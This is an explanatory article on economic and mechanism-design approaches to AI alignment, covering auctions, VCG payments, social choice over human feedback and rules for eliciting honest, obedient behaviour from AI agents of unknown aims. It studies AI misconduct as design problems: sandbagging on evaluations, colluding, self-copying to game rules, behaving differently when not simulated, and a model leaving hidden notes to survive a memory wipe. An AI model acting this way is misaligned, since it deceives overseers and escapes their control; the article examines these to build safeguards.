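# Economic and mechanism-design approaches to AI alignment

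## What is mechanism design, and how does it apply to AI alignment?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players, who know things the designer does not, still produce the result the designer wants. Economists use it to design auctions, voting procedures, taxes and regulation. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes it as game theory in reverse, because it starts from a result and looks for a game that leads there, instead of predicting how people will play a given game. In recent years, some economists and computer scientists have applied it to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as society or the people it serves want it to.

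*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with an example about dividing a cake. Two AI agents each want as much cake as they can get, and a human wants them to have equal shares. If the agent that cuts also picks first, it takes everything. If it has to pick second, it cuts the cake in half, because it would be left with the smaller piece of an uneven cut. This rule produces equal shares without retraining either agent or making it less greedy. The example is easy because the human knows exactly what both agents want and can see where the cake is cut. With real AI systems, people often lack both kinds of knowledge.

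### Principals, agents and types

Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf the agent, and the person or body they act for the principal. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder has their own aims and knows things the homeowner doesn't, such as what the job really costs. This is the principal-agent problem. A contract that covered every circumstance would solve it, but nobody can write one. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see the same difficulty in AI development. The developer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the specification of the reward (for a trained model, usually the training signal that makes a behaviour more or less likely) serves as the contract and is just as incomplete. So even though AI agents are optimisers, their developers cannot be sure what they are optimising.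 Hadfield and Koh cite a language model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then also suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin.

An agent's *type* is everything private to it that matters to the designer: its aims, its abilities and what it knows. In a simple auction, the type is one number, how much the item is worth to the bidder. An AI agent's type has more parts. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), it includes the actions the agent can carry out, its payoffs, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive.

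A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what agents report or do into outcomes and rewards. The definition goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007).

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting its type truthfully and, where it also acts, by doing as asked. For reports alone, Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the strong version as an inequality. Take one agent whose true type is $s$. Let $z$ be any lie it might tell, $r$ the reports of everyone else, $f$ the rule that maps reports to outcomes, and $U_s$ the payoff that an agent of type $s$ gets from an outcome. Then

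$$U_s\big(f(s, r)\big) \ge U_s\big(f(z, r)\big)$$

must hold for every agent, every true type, every lie and every set of reports by the others. Truth is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever anyone else does. A weaker, Bayesian version requires only that truth be best on average, given what the agent believes about the others.

Reasonable-looking rules often fail this test. In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade whenever Peter valued the piano more. But Erika gains by asking for slightly more than her true value, because she loses only sales that would have gained her little and gets a better price on the rest. Peter gains by offering slightly less than his true value for the same reason. If both values are spread evenly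 between 0 and 1, and each person's price is a linear function of their value, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. Both misreport because each person's report affects the price they pay or receive.

### The second-price auction

A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, can remove that link. Suppose three AI systems want the same hour on a processor, worth 9 to system A, 6 to B and 2 to C. If all three bid their true values, A wins and pays 6, for a gain of 3. The table shows what happens to each system if it alone changes its bid.

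| System | True value | Honest bid | Bidding higher | Bidding lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Wins, pays 6, gains 3 | Still wins, still pays 6 | Above 6, no change; below 6, loses the hour and gains 0 |
| B | 6 | Gains 0 | Below 9, no change; above 9, wins, pays 9 and is 3 worse off | No change |
| C | 2 | Gains 0 | Below 9, no change; above 9, wins, pays 9 and is 7 worse off | No change |

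The same argument holds for any numbers. A system's bid determines whether it wins, but the price it would pay is always the highest rival bid. An honest bid wins when that price is below the system's true value and loses when it is above, which is what the system would choose if it knew the price in advance.

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, chose a variant of this auction for selling slices of processor time to programs. Under the more familiar first-price rule, where the winner pays its own bid, A would try to guess B's bid and go just above it. Drexler and Miller thought this guessing served no useful purpose. Under the second-price rule, a program only has to work out the most it would pay, which is information a market can use.

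The guarantee covers only a bidder who changes its bid alone. If A pays B to bid 2 instead of 6, the price drops to 2 and the two bidders can split the 4 that the seller loses. This is collusion, in which agents coordinate to gain at the expense of the principal or the market.

### Charging agents for the loss they cause

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, extends the second-price auction to almost any joint decision. Every agent reports how much each possible outcome is worth to it. The designer picks the outcome with the largest total and charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others. If $x^*$ is the chosen outcome and $v_j(x)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for outcome $x$, agent $i$ pays

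$$t_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x^*).$$

The first sum is the value the others could have had without agent $i$, and the second is the value they actually get. In the single-hour auction, the others would have got 6 without A, because B would have used the hour. They get nothing when A takes part, so A pays 6.

Now two hours are for sale. A still wants one hour, worth 9, and B wants one, worth 6, but C has a job worth 11 that needs both. A and B win because their combined value of 15 exceeds C's 11. Without A, C would win and the others' total value would be 11. With A, it is only B's 6, so A pays the difference, 5. By the same calculation, B pays 11 minus 9, or 2. The two identical hours sell at different prices because A's presence reduces the others' total value by more than B's does.

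Under this rule, an agent does best by reporting its value truthfully. Its final payoff is its own value, plus the reported value of everyone else, minus an amount it cannot influence. The first two terms add up to the group's total, which the designer maximises if the agent tells the truth about its own part. A selfish agent therefore wants what is best for the group. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality, and the rule works by making each agent pay for the externalities it causes.

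However, the payments need not balance. In the piano example, the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.8 to Peter. Peter should pay 0.3, the value Erika gives up, and Erika should receive 0.8, the value she makes possible for Peter, so someone else has to pay the remaining 0.5.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle narrows the search for the best possible mechanism, which could otherwise have any number of rounds and any kind of message. It states that if some mechanism produces a result in equilibrium, then a *direct* mechanism, where agents simply report their types, produces the same result with truthful reporting as an equilibrium.

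To see why, consider a first-price auction. If three bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the equilibrium is for each to bid two thirds of its value, so A, with a value of 9, bids 6. Now suppose the auctioneer makes this reduction for the bidders. Each bidder reports a value, the highest report wins, and the winner pays two thirds of its report. Lying to this auctioneer has the same effect as changing one's bid in the original auction, which no bidder had a reason to do. So truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same as before. The same construction works for any mechanism. The designer asks the agents for their types, then plays each agent's equilibrium strategy on its behalf.

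The designer can thus look for the best truthful direct mechanism and then, in the Academy's words, "translate back" to something more realistic. The principle also extends impossibility results from truthful direct mechanisms to all mechanisms. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no truthful direct mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside money can make Erika and Peter trade exactly when they should, so no other mechanism can do so under the same conditions.

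The principle does not guarantee that truth-telling will be the only equilibrium, as Novikov points out. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. If B bids 20 while A and C bid 0, B gets the hour for free, and neither rival can gain by outbidding it. Bergemann and colleagues, who prove a version of the principle for AI agents, accept the same limitation and leave the design of rules that prevent collusion to later work.

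### What changes when the agents are AI systems

An economist designing an auction can assume that the bidders want money, but an AI system's aims come out of training, and nobody fully knows them. Bergemann and colleagues treat these aims as one more unknown, about which the designer has only probabilistic beliefs. They don't need the system to have desires in any deep sense. On one of their readings, "preferences" means choices coherent enough to describe as if the system were maximising something. Whether choices are that coherent is an empirical question, and this matters because incentives have predictable effects only on agents that respond to them consistently. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models behaved like textbook expected-utility maximisers, but also cite researchers who dispute whether the models' preferences are stable. Measured preferences can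 also shift with the prompt, so Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as conditional on it. AI developers do have some power to shape what their agents want, which employers mostly lack. Vincent Conitzer's 2019 agenda takes this power as its starting point.

Rewards for AI systems also differ from rewards for employees. A bonus for an employee costs money, and much of contract theory is about getting good work as cheaply as possible. A training reward is a number, and Bergemann and colleagues note that it can be both free and unlimited, although rewards in money or processor time are still scarce. But a reward can depend only on differences the evaluator can detect, and increasing it doesn't fix a bad measurement. Software designers can also prevent some actions outright. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) observes that a computer system can make its rules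 impossible to break, whereas human law can only punish people who break them.

Software is also easy to copy, which can break rules that otherwise make honesty the best strategy. The proof that honesty is best under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule assumes that each agent submits only one report. In the earlier example with two processor hours, suppose that C's job is worth 11 and its only rival is system D, whose job also needs both hours but is worth just 8. If D reports honestly, it loses. But D can copy itself and have each copy claim to want a single hour worth 10. The copies win because their combined 20 beats C's 11. Each copy pays 11 minus 10, or 1, so D gets both hours for 2.

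Developers can erase an AI system's memory, or run it in a simulation that it cannot tell from the real thing. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an agent looks after a user's money, and gets 1 for investing it and 3 for stealing it. The user first runs the agent once in simulation. If it steals there, it never receives the real money and gets 0. An agent that recognised the simulation would invest during the simulation, then steal the real money and get 3. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from reality has to follow the same policy in both. If it steals with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $(1-p)(1+2p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/4$. With these payoffs, one unrecognised simulation therefore lowers the agent's optimal probability of stealing from 1 to 1/4, and a second would lower it to 0.

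There are ordinary reasons to design a machine that forgets. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it learned about everyone else. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that forgetting by design follows predictable rules, which makes it easier to model than human forgetting. It isn't foolproof, however. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting a memory wipe, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

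Finally, AI agents act as well as report. A bidder in an auction submits a number, and the auctioneer decides who wins and what they pay. An AI agent also carries out the task itself, such as writing code or moving money, so the rules have to make it obedient as well as honest. They also have to deter combinations of dishonesty and disobedience, such as pretending to be less capable and then doing something dangerous. Bergemann and colleagues count as a report anything the designer can observe and respond to before deployment, including scores on safety evaluations and behaviour during a probationary period.

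### A short history

Proposals for markets inside computer systems are nearly as old as mechanism design. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* described an auction in which the price of computer time rose and fell with demand and more important projects got better access. Twenty years later, Miller and Drexler proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy and sell storage, processor time and services. They argued that computers were becoming too complicated for central planning because knowledge of the tradeoffs was scattered among thousands of programmers. They saw no moral case for giving simple programs economic freedom, and thought it made sense only if prices led the programs to decisions that served the general interest. The programs served human owners with different goals, and Miller and Drexler paid little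 attention to the possibility that software might develop goals nobody had intended.

Alignment researchers took up these tools in earnest from about 2019, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield analysed alignment as a problem of incomplete contracts and Conitzer published his agenda. Hudson (2022), in *Announcing: Mechanism Design for AI Safety*, invited people to a reading group on the subject and wrote that many safety researchers were enthusiastic about it but relatively little work existed, which he attributed partly to a shortage of people who knew both fields. Language models soon gave economists more to study. Novikov dates three lines of work from 2023 onwards: auctions over generated text, language models as market participants, and social choice and contract theory as frameworks for alignment. By September 2025 Hadfield and Koh were surveying AI agents for an economics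 handbook. A year later Bergemann, Koh and Morris published their general framework, with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

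## What is left to design when the designer also chooses what the agents want?

Economists usually take people's preferences as given, even when they design a tax or an auction to change what people do. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that AI designers also have to choose what a system pursues, how it forms beliefs, and where one agent ends and the next begins. In chess or poker, the rules of the game settle all three. Elsewhere, an objective that looks natural can go wrong. For example, a social network that shows people whichever posts get the most positive feedback may polarise society.

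When the designer can choose what AI agents want, much of the design problem moves from the agents to the humans they serve. An agent that already wants the right thing needs no auctions or penalties to keep it in line, but when a system affects many people, they will disagree about what the right thing is. The designer then has to collect and combine their judgments, which people can misreport just as bidders can misreport their values.

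### Combining people's exchange rates

Standard voting theory asks each voter to rank all the alternatives. Nobody can do that for a self-driving car, which could face an astronomical number of situations. Conitzer starts by assuming that value is linear, so that the value of saving two patients is the sum of the values of saving each. Voters then only have to give exchange rates, for example that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another.

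Conitzer, Brill and Freeman proposed the method in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (2015), with environmental policy in mind. Voters would say how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. A government could use the agreed rates to set taxes on harmful activities or to decide when an old car should come off the road.

With only two harms to compare, the median vote works well. Suppose the median is 6 and one voter thinks the right number is 4. She can only move the median by reporting something above 6, which would push it further from her view. If the group used the average instead, she could lower it by reporting a very low number.

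With three harms, medians can be inconsistent with one another. In this example, a rate of 5 for A:B means one unit of A is as bad as five units of B.

| Voter | A:B | B:C | A:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fay | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each voter's A:C rate equals their A:B rate times their B:C rate, but the medians are inconsistent because the A:B and B:C medians are both 1 and the A:C median is 5. An agent that followed the medians would cause four units of C to prevent one unit of A. It would then be willing to swap the four units of C for four of B, and those for four of A, which is four times the harm it set out to prevent.

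A consistent rule must therefore depart from at least one median. *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies rules that pick the consistent set of rates with the smallest total distance from the votes. The simplest version adds up the absolute differences. In the example, it sets A:B and B:C at about 2.24 each and A:C at 5. But the result depends on the units. If the voters count A in units 100 times as large, every rate involving A becomes 100 times higher, and the differences in those rates dominate the total. The rule then sets B:C at 5, although no voter has changed their mind about B or C.

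Measuring distance between logarithms solves this problem. If $t_i^{ab}$ is voter $i$'s rate between harms $a$ and $b$, and $t^{ab}$ is the group's rate, the rule chooses the consistent rates that minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_{(a,b)} \left| \log t^{ab} - \log t_i^{ab} \right|.$$

A change of units adds the same constant to both logarithms, so the distance stays the same. Conitzer and his co-authors proved that this is the only distance-based rule that is unaffected by units and always picks the median when there are only two harms. In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (2019), Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer give a faster way to compute the rule's result. They also note that such a proof is unusual in social choice, where attractive conditions often cannot be satisfied together.

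However, a unique rule can still give many answers. In the example, Dina's, Eli's and Fay's rates tie for first place, along with every consistent set in which A:B and B:C are at least 1 and A:C is at most 5. Someone still has to decide how many units of C, between one and five, are as bad as one unit of A. The 2016 paper also left open how voters might gain by misreporting their rates.

Conitzer and colleagues observed that whoever breaks activities into parts also has significant influence over the outcome. Suppose everyone agrees that a gallon of gasoline adds one unit of global warming and one unit of energy dependence. One voter thinks the warming is as bad as 2 bags of trash and the energy dependence as bad as 1, another thinks 1 and 2, and the last thinks 1 and 1. The median for each part is 1, which makes a gallon as bad as 2 bags. But if the designer asks about gasoline directly,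 the votes are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3.

Another limitation is the assumption of linear value, which implies that clearing the last acre of forest is no worse than clearing the first. It also excludes the view that no number of minor inconveniences could justify a death, and any concern for how harms are spread among people. Conitzer described the framework as a starting point with significant limitations and hoped that later versions could drop linearity.

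### Judgments in a system without prices

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm picks the swaps without using prices. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg, Conitzer and colleagues, 2020) builds people's moral judgments into such an algorithm.

They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient attributes should and should not count. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour such as drug use, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. For each of the 28 pairs, every participant chose who should get the only available kidney. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94.0% of comparisons,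 and the patient with the opposite profile won 6.4%.

The researchers turned these choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose profile $i$ over profile $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If the top profile scores 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scores 0.236. The gap means that people chose the first patient much more often, not that the first patient's life is worth four times as much. The researchers also did not ask whether two patients of one profile should outweigh three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the highest-scoring set of swaps that achieves that number.

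In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The new algorithm matched about the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, the results barely changed. The exact scores therefore mattered little here, although they would matter more in a system that could give up some transplants to favour certain patients. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and said a real exchange should involve patients, donors and medical staff in setting the weights.

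A one-off survey may also record passing answers rather than settled values. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer about 10-18% of the time on average. In the larger of their two studies, answers to uncontroversial cases were about 99% stable. Disagreement between people is another problem for any single set of scores. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed a method that instead accounts for people's differing priorities, and found signs that it satisfied the group's preferences better.

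### Where one agent ends and the next begins

Self-driving cars of the same make may all run the same software from the manufacturer, built on data they all supplied. In that respect, the fleet looks like one agent. But each car's owner may expect it to put her safety first and keep her location private. Conitzer cites an argument that cars that put their occupants first might even save more lives overall, because the technology is safer than human driving and people would be unlikely to buy cars without that priority. The boundary between agents can also differ from one function to another. Cars could share all their data but each put its own passengers first, or treat everyone's safety equally but keep their data to themselves.

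Designers can also create boundaries between agents by making a system forget. Conitzer suggests that a system can be thought of as several agents if it erases its memory whenever it starts serving a new user. But forgetting makes it harder to say what an agent should believe. In one of his examples, a car's safety software comes on only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half of all drivers are careful and get into one such situation, while the other half are careless and get into two. When the software comes on, there are two possible answers to how likely it is that the driver is careful. One is 1/2, because the software was certain to come on with either kind of driver, so its coming on is not evidence of which kind this is. The other is 1/3, because careful drivers account for a third of the times it comes on. Philosophers have long argued over this puzzle, known as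 the Sleeping Beauty problem. Conitzer thinks designers may be able to use either answer if they combine it with the right way of making decisions.

His case of two identical cars shows what a designer gains by choosing the agents themselves. Each car can play Aggressive or Defensive when they meet. Suppose both get 3 if both are Defensive and 1 if both are Aggressive. If they differ, the Aggressive car gets 4 and the Defensive one gets 0. Whatever the other car does, a car gets 1 more by playing Aggressive, so two selfish cars that choose independently each get 1. But cars that run the same algorithm make the same choice, so the manufacturer can get 3 for both by making them Defensive. A regulator could get the same result by fining Aggressive cars more than 1. The manufacturer needs no fine, but its solution works only within its own fleet. Against another company's Aggressive car, a Defensive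 car gets 0 when it could have got 1 by playing Aggressive, so the companies still need rules between them.

Conitzer is warier of building this kind of reasoning into the agents. Functional decision theory, a recent proposal in philosophy, tells an agent to act as it would have committed itself to act in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor pays an agent $100 only if it expects the agent to do something disastrous if not paid. Conitzer says the theory tells the agent to cause the disaster even if the agent learns of the arrangement only after the predictor has decided not to pay, and he finds this unacceptable.

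### A reward function is an incomplete contract

So far, the designer's main difficulty has been choosing the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that nobody should expect to write a complete one. As with a builder's contract, people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, some things are hard to specify or check, and waiting for more information can be wise.

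Economists have studied how to work with such gaps. They have found that when only some tasks in a job are measurable, a strong reward for those tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weaker reward can produce better work overall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for AI developers who focus on whatever they can measure. They also warn that when a designer tries to fill a gap later, a capable agent might withhold information to protect its original reward function, and the designer might have to compensate it for accepting a new one.

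Their main example is a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, but now there is a vase in its path. The reward function does not mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker paid per box would walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add these unwritten terms to her contract.

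Penalizing a box-carrying robot for breaking vases would not be enough to fix it. Perhaps it should knock a vase over if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but not if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict what the surrounding community would condemn, and to weigh that condemnation against an action. A system could predict condemnation without giving it any weight, so the designer still has to choose what the agent values. But much of the detail would come from outside institutions, which can change without anyone rewriting the reward function.

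### Voting rules inside language models

Developers of language models already combine conflicting judgments, often without choosing a rule for how to combine them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Even where people disagree, the reward model gives each response a single score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises a 2024 argument by Conitzer and co-authors that there is no single true preference to find in such cases, so developers should choose a principled way of combining the feedback.

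*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method ranks responses by Borda count when it has unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to score every response separately. A response's Borda count measures how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative.

Near-copies can distort this count. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response X to response Y, so X comes first. Now add a clumsier paraphrase of Y, which every rater places just below Y. X beats each alternative 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, an average of 70%, so Y now comes first. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the ranking can depend on how often a model repeated an answer. Giving less weight to responses with many near-copies helps, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

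Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters slightly prefer X and 40 strongly prefer Y, their votes look the same as if all 100 cared equally. No rule that uses only these votes can reliably pick the response with the greatest total benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one gives enough information to account for strength of preference.

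Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) returned to the linear assumption in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to see what a designer could guarantee under it. They summarise a model's decisions as a list of numbers $\psi$, which records how far the decisions favour each feature of the options. If $\theta_n$ lists how much person $n$ values each feature, then $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ is that person's benefit compared with deciding at random. The designer can then maximise total benefit while guaranteeing each person a chosen minimum, provided all the minimums can be met together.

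They also describe a rule under which nobody gains by lying. For each decision, the system picks a person at random and decides as that person would. This can go badly when a few people care intensely about something and most people lean slightly the other way. The researchers tested this rule, standard training and maximising total benefit on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. All three left some people worse off than random decisions would have. Floors limited the harm but lowered the average benefit, because protecting a few people left everyone else worse off. All these guarantees become approximate if the chosen features miss something people care about.

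### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making preferences the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone might have no settled view on how many acres of forest are worth a human life, and would only be inventing a number if asked for one in a survey. The changing answers that Boerstler and colleagues recorded fit this view, and people's answers were less stable on comparisons they found harder, although moods and lapses of attention may also contribute. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, which makes it unclear which ones an assistant should serve. The standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

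Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. But those people will disagree about standards too, and will need a way to decide. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written constitutions that some developers use to train models. Writing the principles still requires combining people's preferences, and someone has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

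Setting standards for a single role is at least less demanding for people than setting exchange rates among everything they value. The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues began with a question about such standards. Before anyone compared two patients, participants said which attributes the system should be allowed to consider, and most did not find race acceptable.

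## Can rules make an AI of unknown aims and abilities honest and obedient?

Training may not produce an AI system that wants what its designer decided it should want. Bergemann and colleagues therefore start with a designer who already has an AI agent but is unsure what it wants and what it can do. In their model, the agent's own aims are fixed, and the designer can only choose which actions to allow and what reward to attach to each. She can make these rules depend on how the agent presents itself beforehand.

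### The agent's type and the order of play

In symbols, an agent's type is

$$t = \big(A[t],\; u[t],\; h[t],\; \pi[t]\big).$$

$A[t]$ is the set of actions the agent can carry out. $u[t]$ is its payoff, which depends on its action and on the state of the world, such as which disease a patient has. $h[t]$ is its belief about the state before it starts work. $\pi[t]$ describes the information it will get later by giving the probability of each signal in each state. $u[t]$ represents the agent's alignment, while $A[t]$ and $\pi[t]$ represent its ability, because a more able agent can do more and find out more.

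The designer announces the rules and binds herself to them. Then:

1. The agent, which knows its own type, reports a type, truthfully or not.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which gives an action for every signal the agent might see.
3. The agent privately sees its signal.
4. It takes any action it is able to take, whether or not the plan recommends it.
5. It gets its own payoff plus a reward, which can depend on the report, the action and the state.

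A reward of minus infinity works as a ban, so the same model covers both graded training rewards and plain permissions. The designer's payoff does not include the rewards.

### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

An agent can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond its abilities, so Bergemann and colleagues compare abilities to certificates that the holder can withhold but not forge. They write $t \trianglerighteq \hat t$ if type $t$ can pass every evaluation that type $\hat t$ can, and let an agent of type $t$ report $\hat t$ only if this holds.

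A small example shows how much this helps the designer. The weak type can only do L, while the strong type can do either L or H and gets 0 from L and −3 from H. The designer wants H from any agent that can do it. If she orders agents that pass a test to do H, the strong type deliberately fails the test and does L. If she offers a reward of 3.1 for H, the strong type gets 0.1 by revealing its ability and 0 by hiding it, so it reveals it. The weak type would also want the reward, but it can't earn it because it can't do H.

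Aims are easier to fake than abilities. Suppose two agents can both do H, but one dislikes it by 3 and the other by only 1. The second can claim to be the first, so the designer can't offer it just 1.1 and has to offer both more than 3. An employer would mind paying the extra, but a designer whose rewards are free does not.

### Why a lie and an act of disobedience count as one deviation

Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle that covers actions as well as reports. If the designer can reach a result with one round of messages of any kind, she can also reach it with a mechanism that asks for the agent's type, recommends only actions that the reported type can carry out, and makes it best for the agent to tell the truth and follow the recommendations.

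The proof uses the same construction as for auctions, with an extra step to check that it creates no new opportunities to lie. A stronger type can send every message that a weaker type can, so an agent that poses as a weaker type could have sent that type's messages in the original mechanism too. Doing so was already unprofitable in the original equilibrium.

It is not enough to make lying unprofitable for an obedient agent and disobedience unprofitable for an honest one. Suppose the strong type in the example can also do X, a harmful action worth 5 to it. The designer bans X for agents that pass her test but not for agents that fail, because she believes agents that fail can't do it.

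| What the strong type does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Passes the test and does H | 0.1 |
| Passes the test and tries X | Minus infinity, because of the ban |
| Fails the test on purpose and obediently does L | 0 |
| Fails the test on purpose and does X | 5 |

The agent doesn't benefit from lying alone or disobeying alone, but doing both gives it a payoff of 5. The designer can fix this by also banning X for agents that fail. She loses nothing by doing so, because a truly weak agent could not do X anyway. Bergemann and colleagues use the same method in their proofs. After each report, they ban every action that the plan for the reported type never calls for.

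But bans do not deal with every combination. An AI that lies about its type keeps its own information, which may be better than that of the type it imitates, and can use it to choose differently among the actions still allowed.

### Which behaviour can rewards support?

A policy specifies an action for every type of agent after every signal. Bergemann and colleagues work out exactly when a designer can make an agent follow a given policy using rewards that depend on the agent's report and action but not on the state. They give one condition for obedience and another for honesty.

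An AI that audits accounts gives a simple example of the obedience condition. The designer wants it to flag an account after a signal of fraud and pass it after a clean signal. The AI prefers to pass accounts in both cases, by 3 units of utility after a fraud signal and by 4 after a clean one. A reward of 3.5 for flagging outweighs the first preference but not the second, so the AI flags the suspicious accounts and passes the clean ones.

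Now suppose an AI has perverse aims, and prefers by 2 to pass the fraudulent accounts and by 2 to flag the clean ones. It will flag fraud only if the reward for flagging exceeds the reward for passing by at least 2, and it will pass clean accounts only if the reward for passing is higher by at least 2. No rewards can meet both conditions. The AI collects the same two rewards in total if it swaps its actions, so the rewards cannot offset what it gains from the swap.

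The general condition applies this test to loops of any length. Let $a(t,s)$ be the action that the policy assigns to type $t$ after signal $s$, and let $U_t(a,s)$ be the payoff, before rewards, that type $t$ then expects from action $a$. For every loop of signals $s_1, \dots, s_K$, with $s_{K+1} = s_1$,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ U_t\big(a(t,s_k),\,s_k\big) - U_t\big(a(t,s_{k+1}),\,s_k\big) \Big] \ge 0.$$

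In words, the agent must not gain in total by taking, after each signal, the action meant for the next signal in the loop. The sum is −3 + 4 = 1 for the AI that dislikes flagging and −2 − 2 = −4 for the perverse one.

The honesty condition makes the same argument about types. After each report, the agent faces a set of rewards and bans meant for the type it reported, and the designer can add a fixed bonus to any report. If every type in a loop takes the rewards meant for the next type, the bonuses only change hands, so they cannot outweigh a total gain from the exchange. Let $G_t(\hat t)$ be what type $t$ expects, before bonuses, if it reports $\hat t$ and then does whatever suits it best. For every loop of types in which each can pass for the next, so that $t_k \trianglerighteq t_{k+1}$, and in which no $G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})$ is minus infinity,

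$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ G_{t_k}(t_k) - G_{t_k}(t_{k+1}) \Big] \ge 0.$$

This covers lies followed by disobedience, because the liar chooses its own actions in $G_t(\hat t)$. Rewards can support a policy if and only if every type passes the obedience test and some choice of rewards both secures obedience and passes the honesty test.

In the example with L and H, the strong type can pass for the weak one but not the reverse. There is no loop, so the honesty condition holds automatically, and a large enough bonus will always get the strong type to reveal itself. Loops arise among types that can pass for each other, such as equally able agents with different aims. So if rewards are unlimited, hidden aims constrain the designer more than hidden abilities do.

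For any particular policy, a computer can check both conditions quickly by solving a linear program. Finding the best policy is much harder, because there are so many to check.

Better measurement can make policies work that would otherwise fail. If the designer later learns which accounts were fraudulent, she can reward the AI for flagging those accounts and passing the rest, and even the perverse AI will obey. If she can measure both the action and the state exactly, she can always get the result she wants. If she can measure only the state, she can reward the AI for predicting it accurately, but she cannot make the AI act on its predictions.

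### Pretending to be less able on evaluations

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that make a model's deployment depend on how capable it proves in testing. Bergemann and colleagues treat such a policy as a mechanism in which the model's test score serves as its report and the designer sets the model's permissions in response. They ask when a model would gain by scoring low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

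The state $\theta$ is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI observes it exactly. The human wants the action $a$ to match the state, and the AI wants it to be higher by a bias $b$. Their payoffs are

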